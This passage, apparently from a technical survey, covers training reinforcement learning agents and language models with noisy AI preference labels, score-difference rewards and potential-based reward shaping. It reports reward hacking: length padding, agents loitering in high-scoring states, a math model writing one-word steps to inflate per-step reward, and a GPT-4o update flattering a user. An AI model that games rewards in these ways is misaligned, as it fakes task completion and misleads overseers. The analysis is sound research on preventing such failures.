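| β | Share of 450-word responses | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 2% | 0.93 |
| 0.3 | 10% | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.64 |

A strong penalty keeps the small benefit of slightly longer answers and blocks most of the padding. Lambert reports that the penalty is still the most widely used restraint in 2026, and that other methods tend to last only one generation of models.

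The penalty depends only on how far the policy has moved, so it also discourages excellent answers that the starting model rarely gives. That may be why a stronger penalty didn't help, and sometimes made results worse, when Gao and colleagues tried it against random noise in DPO. Random flips had already shrunk the score gaps, and a larger β holds the policy back further. The penalty is better suited to a reward that is right near the starting model and wrong far from it, as the length-biased reward is.

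### Better labels, a worse reward model and a better policy

If label accuracy determined how good a policy turns out, a designer could choose a labeller by auditing its labels and skip the expensive comparison of trained policies. Lee and colleagues tested this on summaries by training two policies that differed only in the labeller's prompt. The labeller agreed with people 76.1% of the time with a plain prompt and 78.0% with a detailed prompt that asked for reasons. Human raters preferred the policy trained on labels from the detailed prompt 59% of the time, or 55% after adjusting for summary length.

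That is a surprisingly large effect for a two-point difference in agreement. Even more strangely, the better policy came from the less accurate reward model. On human preferences that neither reward model had trained on, the one from the detailed prompt was right 74.2% of the time and the one from the plain prompt 77.9%.

Although the two-point gap in label accuracy above went with a clear preference between policies, a 15-point gap between labels from the extra-small and large PaLM 2 had little visible effect. The extra-small model's labels agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs, and the reward model trained on them was right 66.4% of the time. Raters preferred the policy trained with that reward model to the starting model 68% of the time, against 71% for a policy trained on the large model's labels, a difference that was not statistically significant.

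Some of this may be chance. Each policy came from a single training run. The significance test for the 59% accounts for the choice of summaries and raters, but not for variation between runs. Lee and colleagues say two policies are too few for a general conclusion.

There are also reasons to expect such reversals. Accuracy ignores the size of the score gaps, which determines how far the policy moves. The detailed prompt asked for reasons, which in later tests on other models pushed soft labels close to 0 or 1. If the same happened here, the reward model would have learned larger gaps, and with the same β its policy would have moved further from the starting model. (Lee and colleagues did not report the gaps, so this is only a possible explanation.)

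The human labels used as the standard also contain errors, so a reward model's correct predictions can be scored as wrong. *RLTHF* (2025) took human labels on this kind of summary data and reversed the 20% that a trained reward model disagreed with. DPO on the altered labels gave a better policy than DPO on the originals.

Later experiments found that wrong labels can harm policy quality much more than accuracy, or the reverse. In the tests with patterned flips by Xu, Ye and colleagues, 10% of wrong labels on HH_Golden lowered the model's accuracy by about five points, but its win rate against the starting model fell from 87% to 34%. On another dataset, UltraFeedback, 40% of wrong labels lowered accuracy from 68% almost to chance, yet the win rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Another language model judged these comparisons, so the judge's own preferences may account for part of the second result.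 In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), noise in labels about the strength of preferences lowered one method's win rate while its test accuracy rose slightly.

Accuracy is still useful for detecting large problems. A labeller near chance provides little training signal, and a large drop in accuracy between two versions of a prompt is worth investigating. But a difference of a few points is a poor basis for choosing between two reasonably good labellers. It is more reliable to train a small policy on each set of labels and have people compare the policies' outputs.

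### Signs during training

The clearest warning sign is a reward that keeps rising while an independent measure of quality levels off or falls. Lambert describes an early Anthropic experiment in which researchers split a set of preference labels in half and trained a reward model on each half. They trained the policy on one reward model and used the other as a check. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model no longer carried over to the second.

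That check detects a policy that exploits chance patterns in one sample of labels, but it can't detect a bias of the labeller, because both halves contain it. A second reward model trained on the length-biased labeller's choices would also give high scores to 450-word answers. Detecting the bias requires evidence from another source, such as a small number of human comparisons at intervals during training or, for an agent, the rate at which it completes the task.

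Output length is easy to track and is often the first thing to change. In the study by Lee and colleagues, the average summary grew from 132 characters to 164 after training with AI labels and to 161 after training with human labels, so longer output alone does not show that the AI labeller is at fault.

Another sign is that several summaries from the AI-trained policy ended with the same question, "How do I get over this?", which the original posts had not asked. Policies trained on either kind of label also added stray full stops and spaces at the end, which the team thought might be reward hacking. They removed these symbols automatically before showing the summaries to raters. This made the comparison of content fairer, but it is worth counting such symbols before removing them.

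For chat models, Lambert lists stock openings such as "Certainly!", hedging, excessive apologies, needless refusals and flattery. In April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, a user told the model that they felt like "god" and a "prophet", and it answered with admiration. In more extreme cases, a policy switches languages, repeats text or fills its answers with special characters. A sudden jump in the KL divergence may accompany such a breakdown, or may be caused by a bug.

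None of these signs identifies the cause by itself. Lambert calls the link between kinds of training error and the failures they lead to an open research question. To find out whether the labels are at fault, the designer can pair responses from before and after the problem appeared and have both people and the labeller judge each pair. If the labeller prefers the padded or flattering response, the fault is in the labels, and retraining the reward model on more of them won't help. If the labeller prefers the earlier response but the reward model doesn't, the reward model is stale or has fitted its labels badly.

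In a game or a simulator, wrong labels can lead an agent to stand still in an overrated state or move back and forth between two squares. Its total reward climbs, but the share of episodes in which it reaches the goal stays flat. In the locked-door grid, an agent trained on the straight-line labeller's scores could stay by the wall nearest to the goal and collect a high reward until time runs out, without picking up the key.

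## Rewarding the change in score instead of the score

The agent by the wall earns a high reward at every step because its reward is the score of its current state. This method, score-as-reward, is the usual way to use a reward model for agents. Lin and colleagues proposed rewarding the agent for the change in score from one step to the next instead. An agent that stands by the wall then earns nothing, however high the score of that square. They developed this score-difference reward for labellers that hallucinate and give contradictory labels, and argued that it shrinks to zero wherever the labeller is unsure.

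### From rankings to rewards

The method has four steps:

1. Sample pairs of consecutive states at random from the environment.
2. Have a language model rank each pair by progress towards a goal described in words.
3. Train a reward model on the rankings with the usual cross-entropy loss, so that every state s gets a score r(s).
4. Train an agent by reinforcement learning, with this reward for moving from state s to state s′:

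reward = r(s′) − r(s)

Only the last step, rewarding the change in score, departs from standard practice. Suppose an agent passes through states that score 1.0, 1.4, 1.3 and 2.0. If the reward is the score of each new state, the agent receives 1.4, 1.3 and 2.0, a total of 4.7. If the reward is the change in score, it receives 0.4, −0.1 and 0.7, a total of 1.0, which is the last score minus the first. Before discounting, the changes in score add up to the same total on every route between the same two states, and to zero on a route that returns to its starting state.

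Subtracting scores also removes the effect of their arbitrary zero point. Adding 100 to every score raises every reward by 100 under score-as-reward but changes nothing under score-difference. Lin and colleagues consider this a practical advantage, because users of score-as-reward often have to normalise the scores, cut off low ones or subtract a penalty at each step, and the right settings vary from task to task.

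### How contradictory rankings remove the reward

Suppose the labeller judges the same two states many times and a share c of its answers favours state a, which has the same effect as one soft label of c. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap d = r(a) − r(b) is σ(d) − c. The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, so σ(d) = c and

d = ln(c / (1 − c))

| Share of answers that favour a | Fitted gap |
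|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 |

Under score-difference, the agent's reward for moving from b to a equals the gap between their scores. A labeller that favours a nine times out of ten produces a reward of 2.20 for that move, and one that favours it six times out of ten produces 0.41.

The theorem in Lin and colleagues' paper covers the bottom of this range. If the answers split evenly, the loss for the pair is −½ log(p(1 − p)), where p is the reward model's probability of preferring a. The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = ½, so the loss can't fall below log 2, about 0.69, and it reaches that value only when the two scores are equal. As the answers approach an even split, the scores converge and the reward for moving between the states goes to zero. When the score itself is the reward, equal scores give both states the same reward, which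 may still be high.

The proof holds the loss on all other pairs fixed, but neighbouring states also appear in other comparisons, which can keep their scores apart. Suppose four squares form a block. On three sides of the block, the labeller favours the next square clockwise with 90% confidence, and on the fourth side its answers split evenly. The best fit then has a score gap of 0.44 on each of the first three sides, which adds up to a gap of 1.33 across the fourth. The agent therefore gains or loses 1.33 for a step between two squares that the labeller could not rank.

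In practice, this kind of spillover seems to have been mild. Lin and colleagues mapped the learned scores over a grid with two locked doors. When every ranking was right, the scores rose smoothly from the first room to the last, roughly along the correct route. When the rankings in one block of squares split evenly, the scores outside the block still rose gradually, but when all rankings split evenly, the scores were flat across the whole grid.

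### Six tasks with one query per pair

Lin and colleagues tested the method on three grid worlds and three simulated robotics tasks from the MuJoCo benchmark. NoLock is a grid with no locked door, Lock has one locked door and its key, and MultiLock has two of each. The robotics tasks were balancing a pole on a cart (Inverted Pendulum), moving an arm to a target (Reacher) and making a one-legged robot hop forward (Hopper). The labellers ranked 2,500 pairs of states for NoLock, 3,500 for Lock, 6,000 for MultiLock and 1,000 for each robotics task.

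A program could compute the true order only in the grids. There, the team measured how often the labeller was right on 1,000 pairs, and how often the reward model trained on its labels was right:

| Labeller | NoLock: labels / reward model | Lock: labels / reward model | MultiLock: labels / reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 69% / 77% | 54% / 55% | 58% / 66% |
| Mixtral | 76% / 89% | 65% / 74% | 60% / 66% |
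| Llama-3 70B | 93% / 98% | 89% / 97% | 90% / 96% |
| GPT-4 | 100% / 100% | 98% / 98% | 99% / 99% |

For each labeller and each kind of reward, they trained five agents from random starting policies. They also trained agents on the standard hand-written rewards. When the reward was the score itself, they normalised the scores to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one.

With labels from GPT-4, Llama-3 70B or the answer key, agents in the grids learned fastest and ended with the highest returns under score-difference. With labels from Mixtral or Llama-3 8B, neither score-difference nor rewarding the score itself worked on Lock or MultiLock, even though Mixtral's reward model ranked 74% of the Lock pairs correctly. These weaker labellers answered each question only once. A single answer does not show how uncertain the labeller was, so the reward model can detect that uncertainty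 only where labels for similar pairs contradict each other.

The robotics results were closer. Score-difference did slightly better on Hopper with the two stronger labellers, and on Reacher it beat score-as-reward and roughly matched the hand-written reward. The team describe the changes on the MuJoCo tasks as insignificant in their discussion of limitations, since GPT-4 and similar models left little room for improvement.

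Score-as-reward did better with the weaker labellers, particularly Mixtral and Llama-3 8B. The team attribute this to the Hopper prompt's question about speed, but that can't be the whole explanation, because both methods used the same labels. Using the change in score may alter the effect of a score based on speed. A robot hopping at a steady speed is rewarded at every step under score-as-reward, but only while it speeds up under score-difference. The team did not test this.

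### More queries for each pair

The theorem is about repeated rankings, so the experiments with several queries test it more directly. In the first, Lin and colleagues made artificial labels for MultiLock by copying the correct rankings and reversing some at random until 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% were right. They then combined one to ten such copies to imitate repeated queries.

When labels were 60% accurate, agents earned nothing with one query per pair and came close to the best possible return with ten. This is less surprising given that the majority of ten independent answers would be wrong on about 17% of pairs. But ten queries per pair also provide ten times as many labels, and the team did not compare this with querying ten times as many pairs once each.

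The second experiment used real answers from Mixtral. It gave the most inconsistent rankings of the four labellers, so the team expected it to gain most from repeated queries. They asked it five times about each pair in NoLock, Lock, Inverted Pendulum and Reacher. Score-difference with five queries learned fastest and reached the highest return on all four tasks. Score-difference also beat score-as-reward when both used one query. The biggest improvement was on Lock, where five queries on each of 2,200 pairs gave 11,000 answers, compared with 3,500 in the earlier experiment that failed.

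This is the best evidence that the method works with a real labeller's mistakes, and that labeller was chosen because its mistakes were inconsistent. The team did not repeat the test on Hopper, where score-difference had done worse with Mixtral's labels.

### Giving each member of a team its own reward

*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Error-Prone Language Models* (Lin, 2025) extended the method to several agents working together. The experiments also appear in *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025). When a team shares one reward, an agent can earn it without contributing. For example, if two agents have to trigger two switches and one learns to trigger both, the other receives the full reward for doing nothing. A labeller also struggles to rank two states of the whole team when one agent has made progress and the other has made a mistake.

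In the extension, the labeller therefore produces a separate ranking from each agent's point of view. The description calls that agent "ego" and the others "teammate", and the prompt tells the labeller to assume that the teammate will take the best action for the team. Without this assumption, two agents could each keep waiting to see which switch the other chooses. Each agent's reward is then the change in its own score, or zero if it stays still. Agents with the same role can share one reward model.

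Lin used three tasks. In Two-Switch, the agents have to trigger both switches to open a door. In Victim-Rubble, one agent clears rubble so that the other can reach and heal victims. In Pistonball, five pistons push a ball from right to left by moving up and down. With one query per pair, the results depended on the task as much as on the labeller:

| Labeller | Two-Switch | Victim-Rubble | Pistonball |
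|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Best possible return | Best possible return | Useful policies, learned more slowly |
| Llama-3.1 70B, compressed | Slower learning | Best possible return | Best policy, learned quickly |
| Llama-3.1 8B | No useful policy | Best possible return | Best policy, learned quickly |

GPT-4o apparently had some trouble with the physics of the ball. In Victim-Rubble, it did slightly better than a ranking rule written by people. Under that rule, one agent always had to clear the rubble blocking a passage before any other rubble. Removing a harmless piece on the way is sometimes quicker, so the rule, which served as the answer key, was sometimes wrong.

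Querying the labeller more than once about each pair helped here too. In Two-Switch, artificial labels with 80% accuracy led to the best possible return with four queries per pair. With 70% accuracy, one query per pair produced no useful policies, while four produced some. Asking the compressed Llama model twice instead of once was enough to reach the best return in Two-Switch. Each result is an average of only three training runs.

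The exception for agents that stay still creates a possible loophole. An agent's score can fall while it stands still because its teammate has moved. The agent isn't penalised for that fall, but when it moves again and the score recovers, it is rewarded for the rise. The rewards around a loop then no longer add up to zero, and an agent could in principle gain reward by waiting at the right moments. Lin does not report any agent doing this.

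### Consistent mistakes

The theorem describes what happens when a labeller contradicts itself, but it doesn't cover whether the labeller's rankings are true. The straight-line labeller from the locked-door grid never contradicts itself. If it gives ten identical wrong answers about a pair, and the designer adds one imaginary answer to each side to keep the gap finite, then c is 11/12 and the gap is 2.4. A labeller that is right six times out of ten gets a gap of 0.34 after the same adjustment. The agent therefore gains about seven times as much from the consistent mistake as from the ranking that is right but less consistent.

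The artificial labels could not reveal this problem because the team reversed rankings at random in each copy. This made the errors independent, and repeated queries correct errors of that kind. Mixtral improved with five queries, which suggests that many of its errors varied from one query to the next, but larger models tend to repeat more of their errors.

Position bias acts like random flips only if the order of the items is random. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) used a related method, in which Ovis2, a small vision-language model, compared pairs of images from robot-arm tasks. In four tasks, Ovis2 chose the second image in 81–94% of 10,000 labels. Because the program drew the images at random, similar pairs could receive contradictory labels, which make the scores more similar.

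However, when Lin and colleagues ask the labeller whether a transition is good, they always put the earlier state first. A labeller that tends to answer yes will therefore call almost every transition an improvement. If the data include moves in both directions between two squares, the two labels cancel. But a robot that has fallen over does not get up again, so no opposite transition cancels the label, and the fall can end up with a positive reward.

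### What the discount factor leaves behind

Score-difference looks like potential-based shaping, and Lin and colleagues describe the score as a potential function. The two formulas differ by the discount factor γ, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. At γ = 0.99, a reward one step later counts for 99% as much. Potential-based shaping pays γr(s′) − r(s), and score-difference leaves out the γ. Adding and subtracting γr(s′) shows what that does:

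r(s′) − r(s) = (1 − γ) r(s′) + [γ r(s′) − r(s)]

The bracket is the potential-based term. Over an endless episode that starts in state s₀, its discounted sum is

[γ r(s₁) − r(s₀)] + γ[γ r(s₂) − r(s₁)] + γ²[γ r(s₃) − r(s₂)] + …

Each score after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all the scores cancel except −r(s₀). The agent's choices can't change its starting state, so the bracket doesn't affect how policies rank. The remaining term, (1 − γ) r(s′), is the reward from score-as-reward multiplied by a constant, which is 0.01 at γ = 0.99.

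In endless episodes, then, the two rewards have exactly the same best policies. If a labeller wrongly ranks a half-open drawer above a fully open one, and the robot's task is to keep the drawer open permanently, the best policy under either reward is to hold it half open. Rewarding the change also makes the rewards from the scores smaller, so a penalty for using force, for example, weighs a hundred times as much against them as before, unless the designer rescales it.

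Lin and colleagues train their agents without a task reward, so in an endless episode the leftover term is the only part of the reward that distinguishes good policies from bad ones. The designer couldn't correct the reward just by putting the γ back, because every policy would then receive the same total. The guarantee for potential-based shaping doesn't apply here, because it only preserves the best policies under an existing task reward.

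Müller and Kudenko write that the method can learn sub-optimal policies because it departs from potential-based shaping. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes the same point about generated rewards that leave out the discount correction. *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls the wider danger for robots a "semantic trap", in which the agent pursues high scores at intermediate steps at the expense of the task.

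### Loitering and finishing

The two rewards lead to different behaviour when reaching the goal ends the episode. Suppose an agent is in a state A that scores 1, the goal scores 3, and γ is 0.99. If the score is the reward, staying in A earns 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, while finishing earns 3 once. The better the agent learns to maximise this reward, the more consistently it avoids the goal, even though the labeller ranked the two states correctly. With a time limit of 100 steps, staying in A is still worth about 63.

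Under the score-difference reward, the agent earns a reward of 0 for staying and 3 − 1 = 2 for finishing, so it finishes. Waiting first adds no reward and reduces the 2 by 1% per step. The table also includes the same scores with 2 subtracted from each, and a case where the labeller consistently ranks A above the goal.

| Score of A | Score of goal | Score-as-reward: stay / finish | Score-difference: stay / finish |
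|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 100 / 3 | 0 / 2 |
| −1 | 1 | −100 / 1 | 0 / 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 300 / 1 | 0 / −2 |

The first two rows describe the same preferences, because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between scores. But using the score as the reward makes the agent loiter in one case and finish in the other, so whether it completes its task can depend on where the normalisation happens to put zero. Rewarding the change in score leads to the same behaviour in both rows.

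In the last row, the agent never finishes under either reward because the labeller scored the goal lower than a state on the way to it. Subtracting one score from another does not correct that mistake.

The earlier identity explains the pattern. When an episode ends at the goal, score-difference ranks policies as if the agent kept collecting the goal's score for ever. In the first row, doing so would be worth 300, compared with 100 for staying in A. Multiplying both by 0.01 and subtracting the starting score of 1 gives the 2 and the 0 in the table. The best policy still depends on the scores, but the agent no longer gives up all future score by finishing.

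Rewarding the change in score helps even with the straight-line labeller. Suppose the square by the wall scores 5, the square with the key scores 2 and the goal scores 7. The key is six steps from the wall and the goal is twelve steps from the key, with the score changing evenly along the way. Under score-as-reward, waiting by the wall for 100 steps gives a discounted return of about 317, while fetching the key and walking to the goal gives less than 76. Under score-difference, waiting gives 0. The reward for the detour is -0.5 per step on the way to the key and about 0.42 per step from there to the goal, for a discounted return of about 1.5, so the best policy is to fetch the key.

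That result holds only if the goal's score is high enough. If the goal scored 5.2 instead of 7, the detour would be worth −0.07 and the agent would do better to stay put. Even when the score is high enough, the labels make the right policy hard to find, because every step towards the key lowers the reward and an agent that has never opened the door has no reason to keep going.

The goal's score matters most under this method, but it may also be one of the least reliable. An agent that moves at random seldom reaches the goal, so few of the sampled pairs may include it. Lin and colleagues assume they can freely sample pairs of consecutive states, which is realistic in most simulators. They acknowledge this assumption fails in the real world, and suggest alternating between training the policy and sampling new pairs.

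### The step penalty

Lin and colleagues argue that rewarding the change in score makes per-step penalties unnecessary, since ordinary discounting can serve the same purpose. In their main experiments, however, they subtracted a constant penalty at every step for both kinds of reward in every task except Reacher, where they penalised torque instead. They also write that both kinds of reward lead to reward hacking without such post-processing.

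The loitering example shows why the size of the penalty matters much more under score-as-reward than under score-difference. With A at 1 and the goal at 3, score-as-reward makes finishing the better choice only if the penalty exceeds about 0.98 per step, which is nearly A's whole score. That threshold changes whenever the scores shift. Under score-difference, finishing is better with any penalty or none, and a small penalty can also make up for a goal wrongly scored below A. With A at 3 and the goal at 1, the penalties for staying add up to 100 times the per-step penalty, so a per-step penalty above about 0.02 outweighs the loss of 2 from finishing.

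By the same arithmetic, the penalty can encourage failure when failure ends the episode. If falling over lowers a robot's score by 2, a penalty above 0.02 makes falling better than standing still for ever. A designer who raises the penalty to stop loitering has to check for other ways the agent could end the episode.

The team tested how sensitive the two rewards are to the penalty by varying it while training agents on Lock. The scores were learned from correct rankings, so labelling errors did not affect the results. Under score-difference, the learning curves stayed close together. Under score-as-reward, many of the penalties stopped the agent from learning the task. The team also tried multiplying the reward at step t by a number such as 0.99 raised to the power t, so that early progress counts for more. Using 0.99 worked well for score-difference without further tuning, while score-as-reward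 needed more adjustment.

### Loitering in written solutions

A language model can collect reward repeatedly by staying in a high-scoring state if a reward model scores every step of its solution, but not if it receives a single score for the whole response. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, to solve problems from the MATH benchmark. It received a reward for a correct final answer, plus the score of each step.

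The model learned to write more steps. One solution began with "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.97, and went on until its rewards added up to 146. As training continued, some steps consisted of a single word or an emoji. These are the model's results on the benchmark:

| Training reward | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 24.9% |
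| Correct final answer only | 30.6% |
| Final answer plus the score of each step | 11.2% |
| Final answer plus differences between adjacent steps | 30.7% |
| Final answer plus capped scores, then differences | 31.4% |

The differences stopped the padding because the intermediate scores cancel when the rewards are added up. Only the first step's score and the reward for the final answer remain, so extra steps add nothing to the total. However, this version subtracts the next step's score from the current one, the reverse of Lin and colleagues' formula, so it doesn't test whether rewarding a rising score helps. It also improved on the final-answer reward alone by only 0.1 points. The reward model in this study was trained on whether attempts to complete a partial solution reached the right answer, not on a labeller's preferences.

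*Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern as in the loitering example. When an agent received a measure of its progress directly as its reward, its success rate rose at first and then fell, while its total reward kept rising. A potential-based version of the same measure did better.

Rewarding the change in score also has a drawback, because a step that leaves the score unchanged earns no reward. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) rewarded each reasoning step by the change in the model's average accuracy after that step. Accuracy stayed the same across most steps, so most rewards were zero and training suffered. To fix this, the method looked a few steps ahead for the next significant change in accuracy and gave the current step a discounted part of it as reward. An unsure labeller causes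 a similar problem in a grid world. The agent gets no reward where the labeller's answers are split, and if they are split over a large area, the agent goes back to searching at random.

### Tasks without a best state

In some tasks, states have no consistent ranking for a score to represent. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-AR3L*, built a simple example called RingWorld, in which an agent has to keep moving clockwise around a closed loop. Every clockwise step is progress, so correct labels form a cycle. If the labels all have equal confidence, the best-fitting reward model gives every position the same score. The score-difference reward is then zero everywhere, as it would be if the labeller answered at random.

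Chen and colleagues found that agents failed at RingWorld when the score was the reward, but succeeded when the reward came from a network that takes two states together and predicts which one the labeller would prefer. The network compares the agent's current state with an earlier one, in both orders. The reward is 1 if the network confidently predicts a preference for the current state both times, −1 if it confidently predicts a preference for the earlier one both times, and 0 otherwise.

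An agent can keep collecting such a reward by going round a loop, which RingWorld requires but most tasks do not. If a labeller wrongly prefers b to a, c to b and a to c, an agent could earn 1 at every step by moving from a to b to c and back to a. Under score-difference, the same loop earns close to nothing.

In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues combined the direct comparison with an ordinary state score. This combination and *RL-VLM-F*, which uses score-as-reward, both succeeded every time on six simpler control and robotics tasks, so score-as-reward does not always lead to loitering. On four longer Minecraft tasks, such as milking a cow and shearing a sheep, the combination succeeded in 52–95% of attempts and *RL-VLM-F* in 29–53%. These figures come from three training runs per task with five test episodes each.

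## Using AI labels to guide exploration while keeping the task reward

An agent whose only reward is a labeller's scores cannot detect that a score is wrong. Many tasks have a reliable signal, such as a simulator's check that a drawer is open, but a random policy may never trigger it. A designer can keep that signal as the reward and use the labeller's scores only as hints about where to go next. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to give such hints without changing which policies are best, even if every hint is wrong.

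### Hints that cancel out

An extra reward that an agent can collect repeatedly may distract it from the task. For example, an agent rewarded for picking up a key may keep dropping it and picking it up again. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a 1998 case in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle got a bonus for progress towards its goal. The agent rode in circles and kept collecting the bonus.

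Potential-based shaping gives every state s a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising the state is. At each step from s to s′, the agent receives the task reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose holding the key has a potential of 1, not holding it has a potential of 0, and γ is 0.99. Picking up the key earns 0.99 and dropping it costs 1. The loss comes one step later, so it counts for 0.99 as well, and the loop earns nothing.

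The same cancellation happens over a whole episode. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_N, its discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᴺ⁻¹[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_N₋₁)] = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

As in the infinite episodes of the previous section, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel, and Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy. The ranking of policies therefore doesn't change as long as the term for the last state is zero.

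The proof for single decisions is just as short. Let Q(s, a) be the highest return the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. It equals the expected value of R + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the next reward plus the discounted value of the best action after it. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, then adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = expected value of [R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

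This is the same equation for the shaped task, with Q − Φ in place of Q. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s). If unlocking the door is worth 0.9 and walking past it is worth 0.5, a potential of 5 changes these values to −4.1 and −4.5, and unlocking is still better.

Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of extra reward for moving between states is safe in every environment. Other forms can be safe if the designer knows more about how the environment works.

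### The potential of the last state

The term γᴺΦ(s_N) depends on where the episode ends, which the agent can influence. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a counterexample with two final states. The first has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Starting from a state with potential 0, the agent receives 1,000γ for entering the first state and 100 + 10γ for entering the second. At γ = 0.99 these are 990 and 109.9, so shaping makes the agent prefer the state with the lower task reward.

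The fix is to set the potential to zero whenever an episode ends, even if the agent has only run out of time. A state where one episode ends can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it.

This rule removes the loitering problem from the previous section. Suppose the agent is in a state A, one step from the goal, and the task reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. If the agent finishes, it receives 1 + γ × 0 − Φ(A), or 1 − Φ(A). If it stays, it receives (γ − 1)Φ(A) at every step, which adds up to −Φ(A) over an endless episode. The total is the same if a time limit ends the episode after 100 steps.

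| Potential of A | Stay | Finish |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | −3 | −2 |

Finishing is better by exactly 1 in every row. The labeller's score for the goal doesn't affect this, because the potential at the goal is set to zero. When the score-difference reward was used without a task reward, an agent next to a goal that the labeller had scored too low did better by staying where it was.

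In the same way, the straight-line labeller no longer affects which policy is best. From the square by the wall, the agent needs 18 steps to fetch the key and reach the goal, so the reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁷, or about 0.84. The detour beats waiting by that amount, whatever the scores of the squares along the way.

*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that when only the goal carries a reward, the rule gives all episodes that miss it the same return, however close they came. The hints can then help only a learning algorithm that uses the reward of each step. The paper's method keeps non-zero potentials at the end of episodes, which gives up the guarantee but is meant to speed up learning.

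### What a potential does to learning speed

The theorem compares policies by their returns and does not cover how long an agent takes to find a good one. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) what the potential does in the meantime. An agent that keeps its action values in a table learns in the same way if it receives no shaping rewards but starts with Φ(s) added to its initial values. A potential is thus a set of first guesses, which experience later corrects. Bad guesses take longer to correct. (The equivalence does not carry over to neural networks without qualification, or to potentials that change during training.)

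Reward shaping can fail to help even when the guessed values are exactly right. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) used the true value of each square in a 25-by-25 grid as its potential. Every optimal move then earned a shaped reward of 0, and every other move earned less. An agent whose action values all started at 1 did not learn the task within 100,000 steps, because it had to try every move, possibly several times, to bring these overestimates down. Starting at −1 also failed, because a bad move could look better than moves the agent had not yet tried. A starting value of 0.01 worked best.

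The size of the potential also matters during learning. In the last row of the table above, finishing is the better choice but earns −2, so an agent that starts with all values at 0 and reaches the goal by luck will at first learn to avoid it. To prevent this when initial values are 0, the potential has to stay below the goal reward.

Small steps forward can also earn a negative reward. If γ is 0.99 and the potential is 0.5, this happens whenever the potential rises by less than about 0.005. An agent that climbs from 0.5 to 0.9 in 100 equal steps gains only 0.004 per step, so it receives a small penalty every time. Standing still brings a larger penalty, but the agent learns this only by trying it.

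In the same paper, shifting the potential by a constant corrected for rewards of −1 per step and for unsuitable initial values. In one version of the grid, however, the shift gave ordinary squares a potential of about −20, while the potential at the time limit had to be zero. Agents therefore received a reward of about 20 for running out of time, and some kept returning to the square where they had once done so.

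### Building the potential from image comparisons

Müller and Kudenko turned these ideas into a method for AI labels in June 2026. VLM-PBRS, short for potential-based reward shaping guided by a vision-language model, works as follows:

1. The agent explores for 10,000 steps without hints, and the program stores images of what happens.
2. Every 4,000 steps, the program draws 20 random pairs of stored images. A vision-language model reads a one-line description of the goal and answers 0 if the first image is closer to it, 1 if the second is, and −1 if there is no difference.
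3. A reward model learns from the labels with the usual cross-entropy loss, leaving out pairs labelled −1.
4. The potential of a state becomes 0.9 × σ(r(s)), where r(s) is the reward model's score and σ is the sigmoid, or 0 if the episode ends there.
5. The program recalculates the shaping rewards of all stored steps with the new potential, and the agent goes on learning from the task reward plus shaping.

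The sigmoid and the factor of 0.9 keep the potential between 0 and 0.9, below the goal reward of 1. A run of a million steps uses about 5,000 labels.

The recalculation matters because the theorem above assumes a fixed potential. Bahrpeyma explains that a changing potential is also safe if each step uses the old state's potential at the time the agent left it and the new state's potential at the time the agent reached it. Updating only the new state's potential in a stored reward breaks the cancellation. For example, if an update raises a state's potential from 0.3 to 0.6, every stored step in which the agent stayed in that state would earn 0.99 × 0.6 − 0.3, or about 0.29. Recalculating both terms with the same potential function avoids this. The agent then faces a series of slightly different tasks, all with the same best policies, and Müller and Kudenko acknowledge that the frequent changes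 may slow its learning.

The experiments used four tasks from Meta-World, in which a simulated robot arm handles an object on a table, and three from Franka Kitchen, a more cluttered scene. The agent received 1 for every step on which the object was in its goal position and 0 otherwise, and episodes had a fixed length. The labellers were the 16-billion-parameter Ovis2 for Meta-World and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL for Franka Kitchen, both small open models that fit on a single graphics processor.

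### Labels barely better than chance

The team measured label accuracy on 100 images per task, taken from successful attempts. The model compared every image with every other in both orders. The answer key ranked images by the object's distance from its goal position, and then by the gripper's distance from the object. Always choosing the same side would score 0.495 rather than 0.5 because 100 of the 10,000 comparisons paired an image with itself.

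| Task | Label accuracy | Second image chosen |
|---|---|---|
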